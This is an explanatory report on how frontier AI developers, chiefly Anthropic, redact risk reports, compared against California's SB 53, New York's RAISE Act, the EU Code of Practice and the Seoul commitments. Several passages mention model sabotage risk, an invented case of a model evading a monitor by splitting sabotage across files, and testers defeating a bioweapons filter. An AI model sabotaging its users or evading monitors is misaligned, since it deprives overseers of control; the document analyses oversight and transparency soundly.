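# Published reasons for withholding AI risk documents from the public

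## The documents, their readers and the ways of holding something back

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write documents about the dangers of their models and often withhold parts of those documents from the public. Some also publish an explanation of what they withheld and why. In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might tamper with the systems or decisions of the organisations using it. The company removed some text from the public version and explained in a note that this text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so.

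In the same note, Anthropic said that an internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and some external reviewers could read the missing text. One of those reviewers, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, received a copy with five passages that the public version lacks (METR, 2026). For most people, the note is the only account of how the full and public versions of the report differ.

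### What the documents contain

A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. It posts marked-up comparisons with recent versions, so anyone can see which commitments changed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Frameworks consist mostly of plans and thresholds, with few findings, so they contain less that a developer might want to withhold.

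A system card comes out with a model and reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Readers can partly check the card for themselves by using the model and seeing whether its everyday behaviour fits the description.

Risk reports are more ambitious. Anthropic says the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers safeguards as well as abilities and includes every model the company runs, even those it uses only internally. It expects to publish a new edition every three to six months. For each of four threats, such as automated research or the production of novel biological weapons, the company argues for an overall rating like "very low but not negligible". It considers both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. Leaving a step out of such an argument can do more damage than leaving a score out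 of a list of test results, because later steps may depend on the missing one.

Evaluators' reports come from outside the developer, and the access behind them varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the August 2026 risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for this review.

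The last type, the assessment of internal use, covers what models do inside the company, including models that outsiders may never use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a summary by the consultant Markus Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised them. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The public can at least try the product that a system card describes, but outsiders have little besides the text of an internal-use assessment,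 so they lose more when part of it is deleted.

### Who reads which version

The smallest group of readers is the authors, who see the drafts and the raw results. Next are cleared staff, who have permission to see material on a particular subject, and then all staff. The board of directors may also read the full version, although it usually depends on management to share it. Outside the company, the readers are external reviewers, regulators, customers (who sometimes get extra documents under contract) and finally the public.

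These groups of readers are not strictly nested. METR read passages of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic had opened to its technical employees, along with other material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the evidence from that earlier work. A reviewer with this access may know more about a risk argument than most of the company's employees do.

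Readers also differ in what they may do with what they read. An employee who disagrees with a redaction can normally raise it only inside the company. For its November 2026 assessment, METR negotiated terms under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, may ask for an external review of a risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition and thought it should next time.

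### Ways of limiting the audience

Suppose the full version of a risk report contains this invented sentence: "The monitor missed 6 of 50 sabotage attempts, all of which the model had split across several files." A developer that does not want the public to read that sentence has at least seven options.

| Way of withholding | What the public gets | What a public reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | "The monitor missed [redacted]." | Text is missing, and where |
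| Unmarked omission | The sentences on either side, closed up | Nothing |
| Summary | "The monitor caught most sabotage attempts." | The general direction of the result |
| More abstract wording | "The monitor missed 6 of 50 sabotage attempts, all of one type." | The size of the problem, without the method of evasion |
| Delay | The whole sentence, six months later | Everything, perhaps after the decision it bore on |
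| Withholding the whole document | No report | Nothing, unless somebody mentions that the report exists |
| Reliance on unpublished evidence | "Internal tests support our view that monitoring is adequate." | Some evidence exists, of unknown strength |

A marked redaction can give readers some information about what was withheld. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, entry 7.7 reads "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between an appendix on the protection levels for different models and one on the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. Readers can guess at the subject from those two appendices, but they can't tell how long the redacted one is because the next appendix begins on the same page.

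When a document doesn't mark its omissions, readers have no basis for guessing what is missing. Mowshowitz found the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) moderately reassuring, on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", but an outside reader cannot test that assumption. The transparency reports that social media companies have published since 2010 raised the same problem. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out that each platform decides what to include and can leave out anything unflattering. They propose a uniform list of indicators for AI developers, not chosen by the developers, which would make an omission visible as a blank.

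Summaries can mislead without containing anything false. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. Public readers were not told how close the estimate was to two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below it. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private text, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its review of that section, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

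Readers often lose less when a developer describes something abstractly than when it redacts it entirely, because an abstract description can omit the dangerous detail and keep the finding. It is therefore fair to ask whether a developer could have done this instead of redacting in full. The question arose over the August report, from which Anthropic removed one incident entirely. The company had a Claude model review its risk assessment and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review ranked the missing incident among the most informative about alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions) and concluded that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

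Delay withholds information only temporarily, but in this field time matters. Anthropic (2025) set an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025 for its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and finalised the report on 26 October. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, a lag that thezvi thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Long reports take time to write and review, so neither gap looks like concealment. Whatever the reason, though, the delay is a problem for anyone who wants to object before a company deploys a model.

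Withholding a whole document is harder to illustrate. The closest public example is a review that could have been withheld but was published. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments without altering any conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

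Readers can easily overlook a report's reliance on unpublished evidence because no text is visibly missing. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, yet Anthropic had given only summaries of some internal tests and a survey. A count of redactions would have rated the section as fully open. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone depends on opaque judgment. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If she is right, a conclusion given without its evidence is worth less here than in a field with agreed tests, even when the people giving it are honest and competent.

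### What a stated reason adds

A redaction mark shows that somebody decided to remove something. If the developer also gives a reason, readers learn what type of interest it wanted to protect and can challenge the decision. In the invented sentence from earlier, preventing misuse is a plausible reason for deleting the words about splitting the attempt across several files, since they amount to a tip for evading the monitor. It is a much weaker reason for deleting "6 of 50", so a critic could ask a developer that gave this reason why it removed the number too.

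A company that says it removed text only to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information also implies that it removed nothing merely because it was embarrassing. The public cannot check this, but anyone with the full version can, so a company that knows such readers exist has some reason to be careful. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further and requires an explanation for certain documents.

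A reason for withholding text is more useful when it is tied to a specific redaction. Anthropic's note on the Opus 4.6 report gives two grounds, joined by "or", for all the redactions together, so a reader cannot tell from the note alone which ground applies to which passage. The commercial ground also involves weighing the harm of disclosure against the public's interest in knowing, and Anthropic did that weighing itself. However, METR warned in its November 2026 assessment that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information they covered.

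### Where the practice came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 is an early and much-discussed example. The report states that it gives no further details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, and cites both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It gives both reasons for the whole list, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld the model's size from rivals or from people who might do harm with it. OpenAI also planned to show more to additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Later practice has the same elements: an admitted omission, a pair of reasons and the prospect of a restricted readership.

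Guidance for developers came to accept this kind of omission. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a set of recommended practices from the University of California, Berkeley. It advises developers to record which risk controls they considered and why they chose as they did, and to publish much of that documentation, for instance in system cards. It says developers can responsibly leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors, information-sharing organisations or other suitable parties can see them. This recommendation does not include telling the public that something has been left out.

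In its pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic said that it had redacted some text, citing misuse and commercial sensitivity. It published reviews by its internal team and by METR alongside the report. METR (2025), which could compare the redacted passages with the published reasons, concluded that those reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version accurately showed where they were.

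## What laws and international commitments require when something is withheld

Four sets of rules deal directly with what a developer may keep out of a published risk document: a California law, a New York law, a European code of practice, and promises companies made around a summit in Seoul. They differ on what a developer must publish, why it may remove parts, what it must say about removals, and who receives the full text. Only the two state laws require a developer to explain removals to the public. The European code lets a developer publish a summary with unexplained removals but requires it to give a regulator nearly everything.

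### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law, usually called SB 53, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

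A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change. Developers of any size covered by the act must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may put all of this in a system card.

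Because the act requires only summaries of the assessments, a developer can leave out a great deal, including disappointing test results, without making a redaction that it would have to explain. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a summary that hid a serious failure could still break the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces in implementing the act.

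Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer may also redact what federal or state law requires it to keep private.

How much a developer may withhold depends largely on the word "necessary", which the California Legislature did not define. On an ordinary reading, removing a passage is necessary only if publishing it would endanger one of the listed interests and no smaller removal would protect that interest. Suppose a system card has a page on how a tester defeated a model's safeguards. Public safety may well require the company to delete the tester's prompts, but it probably would not require deleting the date of the test or the time the company took to fix the problem, so deleting the whole page would not be necessary.

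The list of grounds for withholding is also narrower than the language developers tend to use. Anthropic's note on its Opus 4.6 report referred to commercially sensitive information, a broader category than trade secrets. The list does not include embarrassment or a business partner's wish to stay anonymous. The clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", so a supplier's secrets seem to fall outside it unless another law protects them.

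However, the clause contains no balancing test. If a redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret, the clause does not require the developer to consider how much the public loses. The developer could lawfully remove a passage even if the whole safety argument depended on it.

A developer that redacts a document must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, such as a test result or the design of a safeguard, and "justification" means the ground for removing it and how that ground applies to the information. Because "redaction" is singular, the developer seems to need a separate description for each removal. This fits the rest of the clause, since a developer can only judge necessity passage by passage. But the clause does not expressly rule out a single note for a whole document,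 and it does not require the developer to mark where text is missing.

Even then, the developer owes this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is sensible because if a company has deleted a paragraph about an unrepaired flaw in its login system, disclosing that would show attackers where to look. But it also makes the clause somewhat circular, since the concern that justifies a redaction also justifies saying little about it. A reader who sees only "removed for security reasons" can't tell whether a fuller explanation would have been dangerous or merely awkward.

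The clause still obliges a developer to explain a redaction as fully as it safely can. The developer can nearly always name the ground, and usually the kind of information too. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which could allow someone with the full text to judge whether a short explanation was as long as safety allowed. The clause does not say when the five years begin. The act, also available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require the developer to send the unredacted document to any official, so the full text stays with the company unless somebody obtains it, for instance the state's Attorney General in enforcing the act.

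### Internal use: a summary for one state office

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to the office in writing.

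The office must keep these summaries from everyone except staff with "a specific need to know". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report, but it will cover safety incidents rather than the summaries, and the information will be anonymised and aggregated. The public can read in a company's framework how the company assesses internal risks, but has no right to see the findings.

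The law does not require companies to publish this information, so they do not have to justify withholding it, and the rules on redactions do not apply. Even the office receives only a summary of the assessment.

Companies can publish more than the act requires, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, but it is unclear whether the redaction clause applies to these voluntary reports. The clause covers documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a voluntary report. That argument would be weaker if the company used the same report to supply the summaries that the act requires when a model is released.

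There are decent reasons for a confidential channel. An assessment of internal use may describe how the company monitors its models, which would interest a thief, and how it divides its computing power, which would interest a competitor. But the public may then learn about a powerful model late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

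In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal deployments developers should disclose. They propose questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some call for numbers, such as the share of computing for running models internally that goes to models doing sensitive work, or the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Others call for a rough description, such as whether models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A developer would also say whether it had tried to make a model fool its monitors, which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access.

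The list covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Many earlier definitions included only models that stay inside the company. Charnock and colleagues chose their definition because a publicly sold model can also be rewriting its developer's training code.

For each category, Charnock and colleagues consider the downsides disclosure might have and how to reduce them. If disclosing how a model relates to the company's other models would reveal a secret training run, the company could tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. It could use normalised figures to show a shift in computing power without revealing the totals. The public would learn that models help write code or produce training data, while trusted outsiders would also learn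 where in the process the models do this.

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure may still damage a developer's reputation or lead a regulator to find its practices alarming. They reply that a developer benefits from discovering such problems before they become incidents. That is probably true in the long run, but it may not persuade a company facing bad headlines next week. SB 53 does not allow companies to redact information to protect their reputation, but a company that discloses through a confidential channel can avoid the headlines without having to give that reason.

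Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format for internal-use reports that would satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the European code. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the deployment was safe. The researchers reserve the indicators on insider threats mainly for regulators, and so assume that the public will see a summary of the others, an assumption that SB 53 does not contain.

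On 7 December 2026, Californian legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 would revise and rename SB 53, and SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies can devote to some purposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with stronger enforcement and evaluators embedded in the companies, and lists a monthly report among the provisions of SB 27. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, says the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

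### New York's RAISE Act

New York has replaced the text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, so earlier commentary may describe the old version. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, published by the law firm Skadden in January 2026, describes a version that required a developer to publish a redacted safety protocol and submit it to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division. That version allowed "appropriate redactions", according to the copy in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*. The developer had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years.

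Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's redaction clause, in the State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), follows California's almost word for word. It allows redactions only where necessary, and on the same grounds. Developers must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause was unchanged when Public.law, a site that republishes statutes, checked it on 24 October (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026)). A developer could therefore write one explanation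 of its redactions for both states.

The replacement still differs from the earlier version in three ways. Skadden's summary of the earlier version lists personal information among the things a developer could redact. The new clause does not name it, so a developer would need another ground for redacting it, such as a privacy law requiring its removal. The retention period is now a flat five years, whereas it previously grew with the life of the model. The new section also drops the duty to send the published protocol to two state bodies.

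New York also requires somewhat more substance than California. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Under New York's law, a developer will therefore more often have to choose between publishing sensitive details and visibly redacting them, a choice it can more easily avoid in California by staying general.

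The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires developers to submit confidential summaries about internal use every three months to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. California's clause on sharing reports mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not internal-use summaries.

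The section also exempts internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, but it mistakenly cites section 1421, rather than section 1422, as the source of the duty to submit them. Someone requesting the summaries might try to exploit the error, although the legislature's intention seems clear enough.

The rulemaking section, reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), also lets the New York office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The section does not specify whether those frameworks would be unredacted. If the office required unredacted frameworks, it could compare them with the public versions, a check that neither state's law now guarantees. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

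### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

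Measure 10.2 of the chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies that sign the Code to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and of their Model Reports, the risk reports they write for the regulator. The public version of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove "sensitive commercial information" and text that would weaken its safeguards if published.

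California requires a developer to publish and allows only necessary redactions, whereas under this measure of the Code a company publishes "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company can therefore first consider whether the public needs the document at all. It need not publish a summary of its Model Report if, under the Code's criteria, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. "Sensitive commercial information" is also a broader ground for removal than trade secrets. The measure does not require the company to mark or explain a removal, or to disclose that it made one.

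The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, gets far more. Under the same chapter, a company gives the office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. The company must also send the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

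In a Model Report, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can use these samples to check the company's interpretation of a test against what the model did. The company must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so the office may receive it after the company has used the model internally for months.

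Under this arrangement, an official who can read the deleted passage does not have to rely on the company's public reasons for deleting it. The arrangement does little for everybody else, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, and the public cannot simply get the missing text from the regulator. A European reader may have better grounds than a Californian one for believing that some official has seen the whole document, but know less about what the public version leaves out.

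### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are older than the other three rules and are not law. The British and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

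In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carry out their commitments on assessing and managing risk. Paragraph VII of AGORA's copy makes an exception where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes the promise as limited because of this exception.

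The scope of the exception depends partly on whether "to a degree disproportionate" applies to both increased risk and commercial information, or only to commercial information. If it applies to both, a company should publish a finding when doing so would increase risk slightly but benefit the public greatly. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk justifies withholding the finding. In its note on the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic weighs public benefit only against commercial harm, which resembles the second reading.

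The Seoul test and the one in California's SB 53 can lead to opposite results. If a company's case for a model's safety rests on a training technique that is a trade secret but worth little to competitors, SB 53 would let the company redact the technique if that was necessary to protect the secret. Under the Seoul wording, the company ought to publish it, because the commercial harm is small and the public benefit large. The reverse can happen with a customer list that is commercially sensitive but is not a trade secret and reveals nothing about risk. The Seoul wording would let the company withhold the list, while SB 53 offers no obvious ground for redacting it from a document the act requires.

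The company does the weighing itself, and the commitments do not require it to publish the result or say that it left something out. However, they do call for public reasons when a company changes its approach to meeting them. Companies "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments set no deadline for this, and a company can decide that sharing is not appropriate.

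### The four rules compared

| Rule | What the public should get | Grounds for removal | What the developer must say about it | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at a model's release | Necessary for the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Character and justification, as far as the concern permits | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
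| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same | The same | The same, though the state office may require developers to send frameworks |
| EU Code | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information | Nothing | The AI Office, apart from redactions that national security laws require |
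| Seoul commitments | An account of how the company carries out its commitments | Increased risk; commercial harm disproportionate to societal benefit | Nothing | Trusted actors, "as appropriate" |

An invented example shows how the rules work. A developer's draft system card contains this sentence: "Outside testers got past our bioweapons filter, which we license from Norvane, in nine hours by posing as brewers." The developer wants to remove the supplier's name, the time the testers took and their method.

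In California, the developer has a good case for removing the method on grounds of public safety, at least while the method still works. Removing Norvane's name is harder to justify, because a confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract is not a listed ground. The developer would have to argue that its choice of supplier is its own trade secret, or that naming the supplier would help attackers. No listed ground seems to cover removing the nine-hour figure, because the rest of the sentence already reveals that determined people can beat the filter.

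The developer would also have to explain why it removed the method. The most informative note would be "We removed the testers' method because it still works", but this would reveal an unfixed vulnerability. The developer could properly write "We removed a test method to protect public safety" instead. It could also rewrite the summary before publication as "Outside testers found weaknesses in our filter". It would then have redacted nothing and would not need a note, provided the new wording was not materially misleading. The same will apply in New York from January.

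Under the European code, the public might read that external testing had found weaknesses and that the company had responded to them. The company could omit all three details without saying so, the name because it is sensitive commercial information and the time because a high-level description doesn't need it. The AI Office would receive the result, an account of how the testers obtained it, and a sample of the exchanges with the model.

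Under the Seoul commitments, the developer could leave out the method because publishing it would increase risk. To decide whether to leave out the name, it would have to weigh Norvane's commercial interests against the benefit to other companies that rely on the same filter. The nine hours should probably stay in. But if the developer removed them, it would not have to tell the public, and its home government would learn of them only if the developer thought it appropriate to share them.

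## What developers promise and the reasons they have printed

A developer can promise more about its redactions than the law demands, or make promises about documents the law may not cover, as Anthropic does in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company describes the policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its promises about risk reports hold whether or not California's redaction clause covers those reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

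### Anthropic's rules for its own redactions

In the policy, Anthropic names four reasons why it may redact a risk report:

- **Legal compliance:** export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- **Intellectual property:** trade secrets, technical details of models and training, and "other confidential business information".
- **Public safety:** information that somebody could exploit to cause harm.
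- **Privacy:** the personal privacy of individuals.

Anthropic's reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so a reader who finds a gap in a risk report cannot conclude from the policy alone that one of them explains it.

Even without the open ending, these grounds are wider than California's. In the earlier example of the bioweapons filter, the developer had trouble finding a lawful ground for removing the name of its supplier, Norvane. Anthropic's policy would allow the removal, because a confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract counts as a legal obligation. The policy's introduction even gives "organizations with whom we work" as an example of what redactions protect. The nine-hour figure fits these grounds less easily, though a company that wanted to remove it could try calling it confidential business information.

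Anthropic commits more firmly to disclosing redactions than to limiting or explaining them. It says it "will disclose the existence of each redaction" in the public version, but will only "aim to" keep redactions to a minimum and "aim to give a brief justification" for them. It warns that many justifications will necessarily be very high-level. Anthropic could therefore mark a passage as redacted and give no reason without breaking a promise, though it would have missed its aim. Under SB 53, a developer that did the same in a document the law requires would need to show that even naming the reason was too dangerous.

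In the changelog at the end of the policy, Anthropic describes the new duty more loosely, saying it must disclose "at a high level, when we make redactions". A single note at the front of a report would arguably satisfy that wording. But the body of the policy, which presumably governs, requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of "each" redaction, and a single note would not do that unless the text also showed where the gaps were.

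Anthropic does not promise to say how long a redacted passage was, to say which reason applies to each redaction, or to restore the text once that reason no longer applies. A vulnerability redacted from an August report could stay redacted permanently, even if engineers fix it in September.

The policy also covers heavily redacted reports. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the officer responsible for the policy can make that judgment. If the report also covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research, Anthropic must get an outside review. But it does not promise to tell the public when a report meets the definition, which is probably the most useful thing the report's readers could learn.

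### Redactions that staff see

Anthropic also redacts some of what its own employees read. Until July 2026, the policy required the company to share the full risk report with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text only to "a large number" of employees ("at least 200"). Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic explained this change by writing that, as it grows, some information may be "both material to our risk assessment and highly sensitive", enough to justify keeping it from part of the staff. This is franker than most of its statements to the public, because it concedes that the withheld text may matter to the conclusion. The policy also no longer guarantees what Anthropic told the public in the notes on its earlier reports, that its technical employees in general could read whatever it had redacted.

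The duty to disclose each redaction applies only to the public version. Anthropic says it will also try to minimise redactions in the staff version, but it doesn't promise to mark or explain them. So although the July update strengthened the public's right to know that text was missing, it left most employees with less right to read that text.

Anthropic's policy has looser rules for the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for reducing risk. The policy provides for sharing the roadmap with all full-time employees and publishing it "in redacted form", but it includes no promise to mark the redactions or give reasons for them. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself against goals in the roadmap, so if a goal were redacted, the public would not see its grade either.

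### How the promise has changed since 2024

Anthropic used to promise much less. When it released version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it said it would publish key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, "not including sensitive details". It would give the public overviews of its reports on capabilities and safeguards. Because overviews don't show where material has been left out, Anthropic had no specific omissions to explain.

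That October, the company did print a reason for being vague about one subject, its planned security controls. It said that it had balanced transparency against "the imperative to protect sensitive security details", and had therefore kept its description at a high level. It then gave a long list of controls, with a short description of what each would do. For example, Anthropic said it planned to require several people's authorisation for access to model weights, but not how it would configure the system. The reason was general, but it fitted the list well, because readers could see roughly what kind of detail was missing and why a thief would want it.

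In February 2026, version 3.0 introduced the regular risk reports and replaced overviews with redacted versions of the full reports. The duty to disclose redactions followed in July. By then the company had been publishing notes about its redactions for nine months, so the policy largely formalized an existing practice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, lets OpenAI redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic lists both of these reasons too. The permission to summarise matters more, because a careful reader may notice if OpenAI cuts three disappointing results from a table, but a paragraph that calls the results "mixed" reads like a complete account. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to tell readers whether it has redacted or summarised a disclosure, or why.

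### The reasons Anthropic printed

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published five risk reports or similar documents, each with material removed. When the last came out, The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

| Document | What is missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Some text | It would directly increase misuse risks, or reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit |
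| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Five passages | Essentially the same |
| First company-wide risk report, February 2026 | One whole appendix, among other possible gaps | None in the entry that marks it |
| Update on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some text | It would increase misuse risk, or reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without a matching public benefit |
| Second company-wide risk report, August 2026 | One incident, removed entirely | None that The Next Web mentions |

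The number of passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report comes from METR (2026), which received those passages. In its general note, the company refers only to "some text" and does not give a number.

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had removed text for two reasons. It expected some passages to share information that would "directly increase risks related to misuse". Others would expose sensitive commercial details "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic also used the word "directly" in the note on its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, but two months later, in the update on Mythos Preview, it wrote only that the text "would increase misuse-related risk". By then, the commercial reason had also broadened, from commercially sensitive information in the pilot report to "commercially sensitive or proprietary information".

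Both edits make a redaction easier to justify. Suppose a report identifies the kinds of request that a safety filter checks least often. A company would struggle to argue that publishing this directly increased the risk of misuse, since it doesn't explain how to make a weapon. But it would help an attacker choose which requests to try, and that is enough to justify a redaction under the April wording. The word "proprietary" also makes redaction easier, since a company can own information that is of little interest to its competitors.

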